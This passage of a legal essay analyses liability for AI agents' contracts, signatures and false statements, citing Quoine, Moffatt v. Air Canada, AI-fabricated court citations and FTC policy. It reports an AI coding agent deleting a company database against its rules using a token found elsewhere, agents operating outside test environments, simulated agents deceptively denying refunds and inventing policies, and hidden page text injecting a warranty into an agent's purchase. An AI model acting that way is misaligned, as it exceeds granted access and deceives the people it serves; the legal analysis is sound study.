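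Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought this test left out the most important evidence in any ordinary mistake case, which is what was happening in the market at the time. Under it, Boonen would have had to predict the error, or believe that nobody could ever trade at his price for any other reason. Mance asked instead whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could have seen these trades as anything but the result of a serious error. Boonen had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine cancel the trades because B2C2 would lose only a windfall and nobody had shown that cancellation would harm an innocent third party.

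The majority considered such hindsight artificial because the traders had chosen to deal through programs, without knowing whether they would trade or on what terms, and had not bargained for a chance to review the results. This argument is reasonable for professional traders who had accepted that filled orders were irreversible.

### When nobody chose the price

The majority's answer depends on the program being deterministic, by which the judges meant that it always gives the same output for the same input. They added that such a program does only what its programmer told it to do. Both descriptions fitted B2C2's software, but they may not both fit a language model. A developer can make a model's answers largely repeatable by turning off the randomness in how it picks words, and still not know what it would bid for a rucksack. The state of mind of B2C2's programmer, Boonen, was useful evidence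 in *Quoine* because he had chosen the price.

A wholesaler might accidentally list a $40 rucksack at $4, and a shopkeeper's AI agent, told to restock cheaply, might buy 500 of them. An experienced human buyer would spot the error, and the wholesaler could then escape the sale. But if the shopkeeper is asleep and the agent's developer has never heard of the wholesaler, neither knows of the error. The agent's log might even contain a note that the price was probably a typing error, but no person knows this if no one has read the note. *Quoine* left this problem unsolved, and *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose mental state should count in such a case.

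Under the majority's test, the shopkeeper would probably keep an $18,000 windfall that she would have lost if she had done the buying herself, so she would be better off for not having checked the order. She would lose the windfall if she had told the agent to look for pricing errors, or if she had seen the order in time to stop it and let it go through.

Mance's test suits AI agents better. It depends on the circumstances of the sale and how a reasonable buyer would have understood them, so the court does not have to find a human who was thinking about the price. But it makes contracts less certain, because AI agents may strike odd bargains for good reasons. A judge would have to distinguish a clearance sale from a typing error, though judges already have to do that when humans trade.

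### The passenger called "not yet known"

Germany's Federal Court of Justice also judged an automated deal by how a human would understand it in *Flugticketbuchung unter Einsatz elektronischer Kommunikationsmittel* (2012). In September 2009, a man used an airline's website to book return flights from Dresden to Larnaca for two people. He did not yet know who would travel with him, so he entered "noch unbekannt" ("not yet known") as the second passenger's first and last names. The website warned that passengers could not change names after booking. The airline had decided that software to check names would cost too much, so its system confirmed a seat for "Mr. Noch unbekannt" and charged €365.42 for both passengers. When the man phoned to supply a real name, the airline refused to accept it, so he flew alone and sued the airline.

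The two sides' messages matched word for word, but the court held that a message's meaning depends on how a human recipient could understand it in good faith, not on how a computer will process it. A human at the airline would have understood that the man wanted to choose his companion later. The man could not reasonably have believed that the airline was agreeing to this, because it had ruled this out on its website. They therefore had no contract for the second seat. He got back €182.71 for the ticket, but no compensation for being denied boarding, because that compensation requires a confirmed booking.

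The same reasoning would help a shop whose chatbot agrees to sell a rucksack for a dollar after an hour of clever argument. The customer would have to show that he could reasonably believe the shop meant to sell at that price. Under Virginia's UCITA section, a term that a human adds does not count if he had reason to know that the electronic agent could not react to it. Unlike the German approach, this narrower safeguard depends on what the software can process. It suits older software but gives much less protection when the agent is an AI, which can react to almost any sentence.

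### Terms the user never saw

American courts usually enforce a website's standard terms, partly because the customer had a chance to read them before clicking. As Patel (2026) points out in *Contracting By Agent*, a customer who sends an AI agent never visits the page herself. She might ask it to replace a household product and later discover that the merchant's terms turned the purchase into a recurring subscription. She could have agreed through her original instruction, her account settings, the agent's click or the payment. The merchant, the marketplace and the AI provider may each have their own terms as well.

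Patel thinks this gives users a better argument than usual that the terms are unconscionable, because they had no realistic chance to review them. But courts generally also require the terms themselves to be harsh, and an AI agent's click does not make them harsher. Few human shoppers read the terms either. An ordinary warranty limit will therefore probably bind the user, but a subscription she never asked for is easier to challenge.

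A seller that tricks the AI agent, for example by hiding text in a product page that instructs visiting agents to add a $200 warranty, is in a weaker position. The buyer may not need to establish that deceiving software counts as fraud, because the seller knew that she had not asked for the warranty. Even the *Quoine* majority would probably side with her, since the seller designed its page to exploit the error. Her main difficulty is finding the hidden text and proving that it changed what the agent did. The action logs that the Future of Privacy Forum recommends would help.

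No court appears to have ruled in 2025 or 2026 on whether a contract made by an AI agent binds its user. Patel expects judges to apply established doctrine when such a case arises.

### The 101 two-packs of dog food

A consumer whose AI agent buys the wrong thing will often call her bank before considering contract law. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, limits her losses from unauthorized transfers, including debit-card payments. A transfer is unauthorized if a person other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and she receives no benefit from it.

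In one of Proskauer's examples, a user asks an AI agent for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium" dog food, and it orders 101 two-packs. She expects to pay $30 for one two-pack, but $3,030 leaves her account. If a thief had stolen her debit card and spent the same amount, she would lose at most $50 if she told the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and the bank would have to cover the other $2,980. If she took longer, she could lose up to $500, and possibly more if she left the charge on her bank statement unreported for over sixty days.

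Her AI agent's purchase almost certainly doesn't qualify as an unauthorised transfer under Regulation E. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so the software doesn't count as another person, and if it is her tool, she initiated the payment herself. She could argue that the company operating the agent initiated it and had authority to buy only two boxes. But the rule excludes transfers by anyone to whom she gave her card or login, until she tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. The official commentary applies the exclusion even when, for example, a relative with her card spends more than she allowed. If she keeps the dog food, the transfer also fails to qualify because she has benefited from it. She loses the $3,030 unless the shop takes the food back or she can undo the contract.

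Whether Regulation E protects a consumer from a scam may depend on how the fraudster exploits her AI agent. If he tricks the agent into revealing her card number and then uses it himself, a person has initiated the transfer without authority, and the regulation probably protects her. If he persuades the agent to send him the money, the payment looks like her own, and she may have to bear the whole loss.

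## Signatures, declarations and certifications

Most everyday contracts need no signature, but American law requires one for some, including promises to pay another person's debts and many sales of goods for $500 or more. The shopkeeper's $9,000 order for rucksacks needs a signature unless she has already paid for the goods or accepted them.

A signature identifies the signer and shows that she adopts the text as her own. Signing also gives her a moment to reconsider. When an AI agent types her name at the bottom of an order, the name still identifies her and may show that she adopts the order. But she doesn't get the moment to reconsider, because she may not know at the time that the agent is signing.

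### Electronic signatures in the United States

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* defines an electronic signature as a "sound, symbol, or process" that is linked to a record and that a person executes or adopts "with the intent to sign the record". The federal E-SIGN Act has almost the same definition.

Whether something counts as a signature depends much more on the signer's intention than on its form. Under UETA's commentary, a voice on an answering machine, a name in an email and a click on "I agree" can all be signatures. Some courts have treated the letterhead on a fax as a signature and others have not, depending on whether the sender meant it as one. Someone who uses a cryptographic key only to log in has not signed anything with it.

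Under UETA, a "person" can be a company but not a program, so an AI agent has no signature of its own, but it can apply its user's. Section 9 attributes a signature to a person if it was that person's act, and the other side can prove this in any way, for example by showing that the system checked a password. The commentary treats the acts of a person's electronic agent as that person's own. It gives three examples of purchase orders on which the signature is the buyer's: one on which she types her name, one on which an authorised employee types it, and one that a computer programmed to reorder stock issues with her name on it.

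Nobody intended to sign that last order. As with contracts, the intent comes from programming and using the machine, so in effect the buyer decides in advance to sign whatever orders it sends. This is reasonable for a program that can produce only one kind of document, but an AI agent may come across a document that its user never imagined.

Suppose the shop is a company, and its owner tells an AI agent to open a credit account with a new wholesaler. The application form includes a personal guarantee, which requires her to pay if the company cannot. The agent types her name beneath it. Section 9 probably makes this her act, because she sent the agent to complete the form. Her intent is a separate question, and she will argue that she meant to sign only for the company. The wholesaler probably has the better argument, since suppliers often ask the owners of small companies for guarantees and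 she chose to let the agent complete the form without reading it herself. If she had told the agent only to compare prices, she would have a much stronger case that she never intended to sign anything.

UETA does not cover wills. State laws commonly let someone else sign a will for the person making it, but the signer must be an individual and must sign in that person's presence and at their direction. An AI agent is not an individual, so a will it signed on its own would probably be void.

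### Signatures and seals in Europe

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, is stricter about who can sign. It defines a signatory as a natural person (a human being) who creates an electronic signature. Britain kept this definition after leaving the EU. Companies use electronic seals instead. A seal shows which company issued a document and that nobody has altered it since, but not that any human agreed to the contents.

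An AI agent can put its company's seal on ten thousand invoices overnight, and no one has to claim that a human signed them. But if a law requires a signature, a human must sign on the company's behalf. In the United States, the company could adopt the agent's typed name as its own signature.

eIDAS gives a "qualified" electronic signature, its most secure kind, the same legal effect as a handwritten one. Among other things, the signatory must be able to keep the means of signing under her sole control, with a high level of confidence. A company needs only to have its seal under its control. A director who gives an AI agent her signing credentials and goes on holiday puts her sole control in doubt, although she could reply that the agent is merely her tool. This affects few purchases, because most contracts do not need a qualified signature.

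### Declarations under penalty of perjury

People sign some documents to vouch for the facts in them. In American federal courts, a witness can often submit a written declaration instead of swearing an oath, but he must personally sign it as true under penalty of perjury. If an AI agent applies his signature to a declaration he has never seen, a court should give the declaration no weight as evidence, because nobody has vouched for it.

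The harder case is a witness who does sign but relies on AI for the contents. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Minnesota defended its law against election deepfakes in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota. Its expert was Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who runs a social media laboratory. He drafted his declaration with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which supplied citations to two articles that did not exist. The declaration also named the wrong authors for a third. Hancock usually checked the citations in his academic articles with reference software, but did not do so here.

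In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino accepted that Hancock had made an honest mistake, but she excluded his testimony and declined to consider a corrected version. She wrote that a court cannot accept false statements, "innocent or not", in an expert's declaration under penalty of perjury. The warning about perjury is meant to make witnesses stop and think, and she found it troubling that Hancock had taken less care than he would with a journal article. She suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked the results.

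A court can exclude a declaration without finding a guilty mind, but a perjury conviction requires one. The federal crime covers a person who wilfully states something important that he does not believe to be true. Hancock believed his declaration. A witness who signs an AI agent's draft without reading it may have no belief about its contents, which makes prosecution difficult. But declarations commonly include a statement that the witness has personal knowledge of the facts. If he does not know what those facts are, he knows that this statement is false.

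### Lawyers who signed AI-written filings

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs or files a court paper certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that, as far as she knows, existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports her position. Judges compare her inquiry with what a reasonable lawyer would have done, so they can penalise her even if she acted in good faith. The Supreme Court called this duty a "nondelegable responsibility" in 1989.

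In *Wadsworth v. Walmart Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming applied the duty to lawyers who had not seen the filing. Rudwin Ayala had uploaded a draft motion to his firm's in-house AI tool and asked it to "add more case law". The final motion cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. It carried his electronic signature and those of two colleagues, T. Michael Morgan and Taly Goody, who had relied on his experience.

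Judge Rankin held that this reliance was no excuse, whether the colleagues had given Ayala general permission to sign for them or merely knew that he did so. Rankin compared them to people who sign a contract without reading it and are still bound by it. Even a quick look would have raised suspicions, because the invented citations had no page references and gave only a year where lawyers normally give a full date. Ayala lost his permission to appear in the case, and Morgan and Goody each had to pay $1,000, according to Law360's *Injury Attys Sanctioned Over AI-Hallucinated Case Citations*.

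This comes close to the case of an AI agent that signs by itself. Morgan and Goody had let their names be used in a process they did not watch, though it included a human lawyer. If they had given an AI agent standing permission to write and file motions, Rankin's reasoning would apply even more strongly. The signatures would be theirs, and their certification that someone had made a reasonable inquiry would be false. If an AI agent filed a motion in a lawyer's name without permission, the court would probably treat the motion as unsigned and strike it unless she promptly signed it.

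Lawyers can no longer plead ignorance of the technology. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined Heather Hersh $2,500. She alone had signed a brief containing 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements, and she then gave evasive answers about how they got there. By February 2026, a database cited in the opinion had recorded 239 American cases in which lawyers submitted material fabricated by AI. The Fifth Circuit had earlier considered making lawyers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output, but it dropped the idea because existing rules already required accuracy.

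Other courts have imposed much heavier penalties. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the Sixth Circuit sanctioned two Tennessee lawyers for briefs with more than two dozen fake citations, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog. The sanctions totaled about $116,000, according to Mondaq. In June 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi found that the lawyers on both sides of a fee dispute had filed AI-invented citations and removed all four lawyers from the case, Steptoe reports. A federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge had already ended the case as a sanction, which can also hurt a client who never signed the filing.

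In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers, Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds, from practising before it for six months. They had filed briefs containing nonexistent cases without vetting the citations, which came from unlicensed brief writers (Varona, 2026, *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations*). The lawyers made things worse by blaming typing errors and repeatedly denying that AI was responsible, as the ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions* explains.

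Although the duty is personal, the penalty depends on how much each signer was to blame. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found three lawyers in breach of professional rules over AI-generated authorities but sanctioned only two, for $3,000. The judge spared the third, a local lawyer who had received the filing at the last minute and accepted responsibility for it, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes another local lawyer who had to pay more than $14,000 towards the other side's costs after ignoring a warning to take a meaningful part in the case.

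### Company accounts and notaries

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a publicly traded company to certify its annual and quarterly reports. Each officer must state that she has reviewed the report and that, to her knowledge, it contains no important falsehood. The US Securities and Exchange Commission does not allow anyone else to sign for her under a power of attorney. An officer therefore does not satisfy the rule if an AI agent applies her signature to a report she has not reviewed.

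If the finance chief told the agent to sign, the filing is defective and she may also be criminally liable. She knows she has not reviewed the report, so she knows the certification is false, even if every number in the accounts is right. An officer who knowingly certifies a report that breaks the rules can go to prison for up to ten years, or up to twenty if she does so wilfully. An officer who carefully reads an AI-written report but misses a well-hidden error may still have certified it truthfully, because much of the certification covers only what she knows.

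A notary is a public officer who checks a signer's identity and either watches her sign or hears her confirm that the signature is hers. UETA lets notaries use electronic signatures instead of stamps but does not change their other duties. Its 1999 commentary describes a notary in the same room as a house buyer. Many states now let the notary and signer meet by video call instead.

A buyer can give another human power of attorney to sign a deed and appear before the notary for her, but an AI agent cannot take this role because only a person can hold that power. An AI agent cannot be the notary either. If a notary lets an agent attach her electronic signature to certificates for people she has never met, she makes a false statement in each certificate, and the notarisation is probably invalid. The sale may still bind the buyer and seller, because notarisation often matters mainly for putting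 a document on the public record.

### Boxes about age and reading the terms

AI agents that shop online will mostly encounter routine declarations, such as a box marked "I have read and agree to the terms". Ticking the box both accepts the terms and states a fact. If the agent ticks it, the agreement generally binds the user, subject to her defences under contract law, but the statement that she has read the terms is false. This rarely matters, because a merchant would struggle to show that it relied on the statement.

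A statement about age can matter more. Suppose the shopkeeper also sells pocket knives, and her website asks buyers to confirm that they are adults. If a 40-year-old's AI agent ticks the box, the statement is true, and it doesn't matter who clicked. If a 15-year-old's agent ticks it, the statement is false, but he has lied only if he told the agent to tick the box or knew that it would. He can probably cancel the purchase, because American law lets minors back out of most contracts. The shopkeeper may still have broken a law against selling knives to minors.

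A shared account makes this worse. If the boy uses his mother's AI agent, it may tick the box because the account holder is 40. The website can then sell a knife to a child even if it correctly attributes the click to the mother's account.

### When someone else may sign

A useful test is whether an authorised employee could have signed instead. An employee can put the shopkeeper's name on a purchase order, and so can her AI agent, because the wholesaler only needs to know whose order it is. An employee cannot swear to what the shopkeeper saw, or certify a listed company's accounts in place of its finance chief, and neither can an AI agent. The agent can draft the document, but the human who signs has to know what it contains and a lawyer has to check it, and this reading takes up much of the time the agent saved.

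Courts cannot observe whether a signer read a document, so the wording of a certification matters. Someone who signs an AI-written document without reading it can often claim she believed it was accurate, but she cannot honestly claim she reviewed it. The Ninth Circuit seems to have relied on this difference in *LNU*. According to the Reddit post *Ninth Circuit draws the line on AI briefs* (adversecounsel, 2026), the suspended lawyers and everyone at their firm must disclose any use of generative AI in their filings for two years. The signing lawyer must also certify, under penalty of perjury, that she personally reviewed the filing and verified that every authority in it exists.

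## False statements made by an AI agent

Most of what a business tells its customers is in unsigned answers to their questions, and AI agents now give many of those answers. Suppose the shopkeeper's business has grown into a company with a dozen employees, and the company puts an AI sales agent on its website. A customer asks whether he can return a $180 rucksack if it doesn't suit him. The agent replies that the company gives full refunds within 60 days, even on used bags. The company actually takes back only unused bags, within 14 days. Nobody told the agent to invent a policy, and nobody read the conversation. The customer buys the bag, walks with it for a month and asks for his money back, and the company refuses.

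If the customer only wants his $180 back, contract law may be enough, because he can argue that the refund was part of the deal and that the shop let the agent speak on its behalf. Fraud is a more serious accusation. A court can award punitive damages for it, and a clause limiting the shop's liability will usually not protect a shop that lied.

### The elements of fraud

To win a fraud claim, the customer must prove a false statement about an important fact, scienter (the state of mind that fraud requires), an intent to make him rely on the statement, justifiable reliance and a resulting loss.

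The falsehood, the reliance and the loss are fairly easy to establish. The agent described a policy that did not exist. The customer bought the rucksack because of it, and he could reasonably believe it unless the real policy was plainly in view. He has lost $180, less what the rucksack is now worth.

The requirement that the company intended the customer to rely on the statement is easier to meet than it looks. The company installed a sales agent so that customers would act on its answers, even though nobody there was thinking about this particular customer. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the older American summary of the law on civil wrongs, also covers people the speaker only has reason to expect will act on a statement.

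The remaining element is scienter, whose classic definition comes from *Derry v Peek*, an English case of 1889. Directors of a tram company had told investors that it had the right to use steam power, when it still needed official consent. They escaped liability because they honestly believed what they had written. The House of Lords held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it, or is reckless about whether it is true. American courts use similar tests. A human salesman who made up the 60-day policy would be liable even if he did not know the real policy, because he would know that he was guessing.

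The AI agent was guessing too, but the customer has to find scienter in a human being and attribute it to the company.

### Whose knowledge counts in a company

Suppose an AI agent promises a customer 60 days to return a purchase, when the company's limit is 14. A returns clerk knows the limit but never sees the agent's conversations. A marketing assistant who joined last week reads the transcript and assumes the promise is correct. Neither employee has acted dishonestly, but between them they have the information needed to see that the statement was false.

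Some courts would let a jury combine what a company's employees each knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not reported the withdrawals as federal law required. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed the jury to treat the bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew. Otherwise, a company could avoid knowing something by dividing the information among its staff.

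Fraud requires dishonesty as well as information, and combining what honest employees knew does not establish dishonesty. Appeals courts have therefore been more cautious in fraud cases. In 2004, the Fifth Circuit held in a securities case that a judge should look at the state of mind of the officials who made, ordered or approved the statement, or who supplied information for it. In 2010, the D.C. Circuit refused to let the government prove fraud on a public contract by pooling what innocent employees knew. The Sixth Circuit took a middle course in its 2014 *Omnicare* decision. It considers the state of mind of the people who prepared, reviewed or approved a statement, and of senior managers who recklessly disregarded or tolerated it after the company issued it.

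The Fifth Circuit's approach makes the customer's case difficult, because no official made or approved the agent's answer. The Sixth Circuit's approach helps him more, because a manager can tolerate a statement that no human wrote. If a manager reads a complaint about the 60-day promise and leaves the agent running, the next customer has a much better case.

Even the First Circuit's approach fails if nobody has read the transcript, because the clerk knows the policy but nobody knows that the agent misstated it.

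The customer can still point to earlier decisions. Perhaps the manager who launched the agent had seen it invent a warranty during testing and went ahead anyway to catch the holiday season. She did not know about this falsehood, but she knew that the agent would make up terms of sale and did not care enough to stop it. *Derry v Peek* arguably covers her conduct. Knowing only that language models make mistakes would probably not be enough, so much will depend on how often the agent invented things in testing, who saw the results and how cheaply the company could have fixed the problem.

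### Securities fraud

Investors who sue over false statements face a stricter version of the same problem. They usually sue under Rule 10b-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which forbids untrue or misleading statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. The rule's ban on untrue statements mentions no state of mind, but the Supreme Court has required proof of one since *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* in 1976.

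In that case, the president of a small Chicago brokerage had persuaded customers to put money into accounts that did not exist. He hid the scheme partly by forbidding anyone else to open his mail. The customers sued the firm's auditors for failing to discover this rule and ask about it. They accused the auditors of carelessness, not dishonesty, and the Supreme Court held that carelessness was not enough. The statute behind Rule 10b-5 refers to a "manipulative or deceptive device", and the Court thought these words plainly meant intentional misconduct. It left open whether recklessness would be enough. The appeals courts have since accepted recklessness, though they often require it to be extreme.

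A listed company that lets an AI agent answer investors' questions without checking the answers probably counts as the "maker" of whatever the agent tells them, because the Supreme Court decided in 2011 that a statement's maker is whoever has ultimate authority over it. But if the agent falsely says the company has won a large new order, and nobody at the company suspected that it might invent one, investors cannot recover their losses under Rule 10b-5.

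Investors may not even get the chance to find out what anyone suspected. Since 1995, Congress has required their complaint to state facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter. In *Tellabs v. Makor Issues & Rights* (2007), shareholders alleged that the head of a fibre-optic equipment maker had misled them about demand for its products. The Supreme Court held that the inference of fraud must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. When an AI agent made the false statement, the company can always offer the innocent explanation that the model made it up. The agent's logs and test results might disprove this, but the 1995 statute generally stops investors from demanding documents until their complaint has met the "strong inference" standard. These rules may be a bigger obstacle for investors than the definition of scienter.

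When *Tellabs* went back to the Seventh Circuit, Judge Richard Posner explained how investors might sometimes win without identifying a guilty individual. If General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs in a year in which it had sold none, a court could infer that someone senior had approved the announcement and knew it was false. That inference depends on people approving a company's announcements, so it is much weaker when software can publish a number by itself.

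The SEC could act over some false statements for which investors would recover nothing under Rule 10b-5. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the SEC, like investors, must prove scienter under the rule, but that negligence is enough under parts of another statute covering the offer and sale of securities.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A customer who cannot prove fraud can sue for negligent misrepresentation, which requires only that the business was careless about whether its statement was true. The customer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known case about a chatbot, won on this basis.

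After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers lower fares to bereaved travellers, and its chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could claim the lower fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. A link in the same answer led to a page stating that the airline would not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought full-price return tickets for about 1,630 Canadian dollars and applied for the discount within days, but the airline refused.

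Moffatt and Air Canada exchanged emails for months. Moffatt sent a screenshot, and an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Air Canada offered a $200 coupon, but Moffatt turned it down and took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that decides claims of up to $5,000.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot. The airline owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had no reason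 to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

The decision has received far more attention than its legal weight justifies. The tribunal's rulings do not bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself badly. It gave Rivers no information about how the chatbot worked, so he never had to decide how much testing a careful company should do. An airline that could show that it had tested its chatbot thoroughly and that the error rate was low might win a similar case. The chatbot may not have been a language model.

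Rivers did not ask what anyone at Air Canada had known, so the case is a good model for the rucksack customer's claim. But American courts are often less willing to allow such claims. Many allow them only against people who supply information to guide others in business, and New York requires a special relationship between the parties, which a shop and a casual buyer rarely have.

### Deceptive practices

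American consumer law avoids the problem of scienter more completely. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that there was a representation, omission or practice that was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices (Ferguson, 2024, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). The FTC does not have to show that the business intended to deceive anyone, or even that anyone was deceived.

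The invented refund policy easily meets this test, even if the shopkeeper could prove she had never heard of the policy.

The company's state of mind matters again when the FTC seeks money. In 2021 the Supreme Court closed the FTC's most convenient route to refunds, and in many cases the agency must now show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. To collect civil penalties from a company that broke one of its rules, the FTC must prove that the company had actual knowledge or that a court can fairly infer it from the circumstances. A company that knew nothing will probably just be ordered to stop. Customers cannot sue under section 5, but many state consumer statutes let them sue without proving intent.

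Andrew Ferguson, who wrote the dissent as a commissioner, now chairs the FTC. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" (Brinsa, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, 2026). He argued that nobody would hold a tool responsible for carrying out a person's order. He added that when AI companies had claimed a system slipped out of control, audit trails later showed that it had followed its instructions. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reports him saying that businesses cannot abdicate responsibility when an agent goes wrong.

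Brinsa notes that these remarks are not law. They also deal with the easier case, in which a company gives the instruction. Nobody told the sales agent to invent a refund policy. Brinsa also describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's main database in about nine seconds, against its written safety rules. It got access with a password-like token it had found in an unrelated file. Ferguson's description does not fit the PocketOS incident. His conclusion can still be right under section 5, because a company is responsible for a misleading statement whether or not it told the agent to make it.

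The FTC has not yet brought a case over an AI agent's own statements. In *The FTC Has Policed 13 AI Cases. None Target Agent Behavior*, Nair (2026) counted at least 13 AI cases between September 2024 and August 2026, all about companies' marketing claims. That may change, because the FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI safety evaluator METR, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. The investigation reportedly covers incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments, and the handling of consumer data.

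### When the developer is liable

Ferguson's dissent deals with the company that makes the tool, Rytr, which sold an AI writing service for $9 a month or more. One of the service's more than 40 functions drafted product reviews from a few keywords. In September 2024, the FTC accused Rytr of supplying the means to deceive consumers because the drafts contained details the user had never entered. Rytr agreed to stop offering the function.

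Ferguson objected that the complaint did not identify any published review, and that a customer could use the function to draft an honest one. The FTC's theory comes from a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that put false wool labels on its products. The shops that bought the products knew the truth, but their customers did not. Those labels had no honest use, and Ferguson argued that the supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use it to deceive. Otherwise, he said, the makers of pencils and printers would be breaking the law.

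His view has since prevailed, and the FTC set the order aside on 22 December 2025 (Holland & Knight, 2026). In the new order, the FTC observed that "almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses" (quoted in Mondaq, *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*).

Section 5 therefore applies differently to the two companies behind the sales agent. The shop is liable for the false policy whatever it knew, because the agent spoke to customers on its behalf. The developer is liable only if it knew or had reason to know. But the comparison with pencils is weaker for an AI agent than for Rytr, whose users had to copy a review and post it themselves. A sales agent composes the falsehood and delivers it to the customer without a dishonest user's involvement. If the developer's own tests show that its agent regularly invents refund policies, the "reason to know" standard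 is not difficult to meet.

A developer is also liable for what it tells people about its own product. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological purposes. The statement would treat these companies as potentially deceiving customers, who have been led to expect accuracy.

### Defamation

Defamation law raises the same question of whose state of mind counts, and American courts have already applied that law to a language model. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official who sues over a false and damaging statement must prove "actual malice". Courts later extended this rule to other public figures. Actual malice means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, and it does not require spite. Recklessness requires that someone actually had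 serious doubts about the statement's truth.

In *Sullivan*, the newspaper had printed an advertisement with several errors that articles in its files contradicted. The Supreme Court held that the files did not prove actual malice, because the people responsible for the advertisement had to have the required state of mind themselves. By the same reasoning, a contradiction in an AI agent's log does not prove that its owner had actual malice if nobody had read the log.

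Mark Walters, an American radio host who talks about gun rights, sued OpenAI over a false statement by ChatGPT (*Walters v. OpenAI*). In 2023, a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling the group's money, but he had nothing to do with that lawsuit. The journalist soon found that the answer was wrong and never published it.

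In May 2025, a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in Walters's defamation suit. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact, because ChatGPT had warned him about its limits and he had the real complaint. It also found no actual malice, since nobody at OpenAI knew about the statement and a general awareness that ChatGPT makes mistakes was not enough. Walters had not shown negligence either, and he admitted that he had suffered no loss.

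The ruling on malice would apply to most AI agents, but the rest of the decision depends heavily on the facts. A customer talking to a shop's sales agent usually has no court papers to check its answers against, and a company trying to make sales will not fill the conversation with warnings. Private individuals and businesses can often win damages by proving negligence alone. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 after an AI summary in its search results falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Unlike Walters, Wolf River alleges that customers cancelled contracts as a result.

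A complaint can also make a company aware that its AI's statement is false. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleged that Meta's AI kept linking him to the 2021 Capitol riot for months after he told the company this was false. Ignoring such a notice is much stronger evidence of actual malice than a general awareness that the AI makes errors. Meta settled in August 2025, so no court decided whether it amounts to actual malice.

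German courts can grant an injunction against a false statement without finding anyone at fault, though damages generally require intent or negligence. In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok, which posts publicly on X, falsely claimed that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement. The no-fault rule for injunctions suits AI agents well because the victim can stop the statement immediately, and a judge need not decide what anyone at the company knew.

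### Deception without instructions

Whether a business was reckless depends partly on how well known the risk is. Researchers now have a good deal of evidence, most of it from simulated businesses, that AI agents deceive people without being told to.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a model manages vending machines for a year. The model starts with $500, pays $2 a day in fees, and has to find suppliers, set prices and answer complaints. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School studied 20 models in the simulation. According to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026), the models denied refunds by describing defects as normal variation, and saved the company money by inventing policies to avoid processing returns. Nobody had told the models to cheat or forbidden them to. Because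 they also paid for their reasoning time, some stopped considering refund requests at all.

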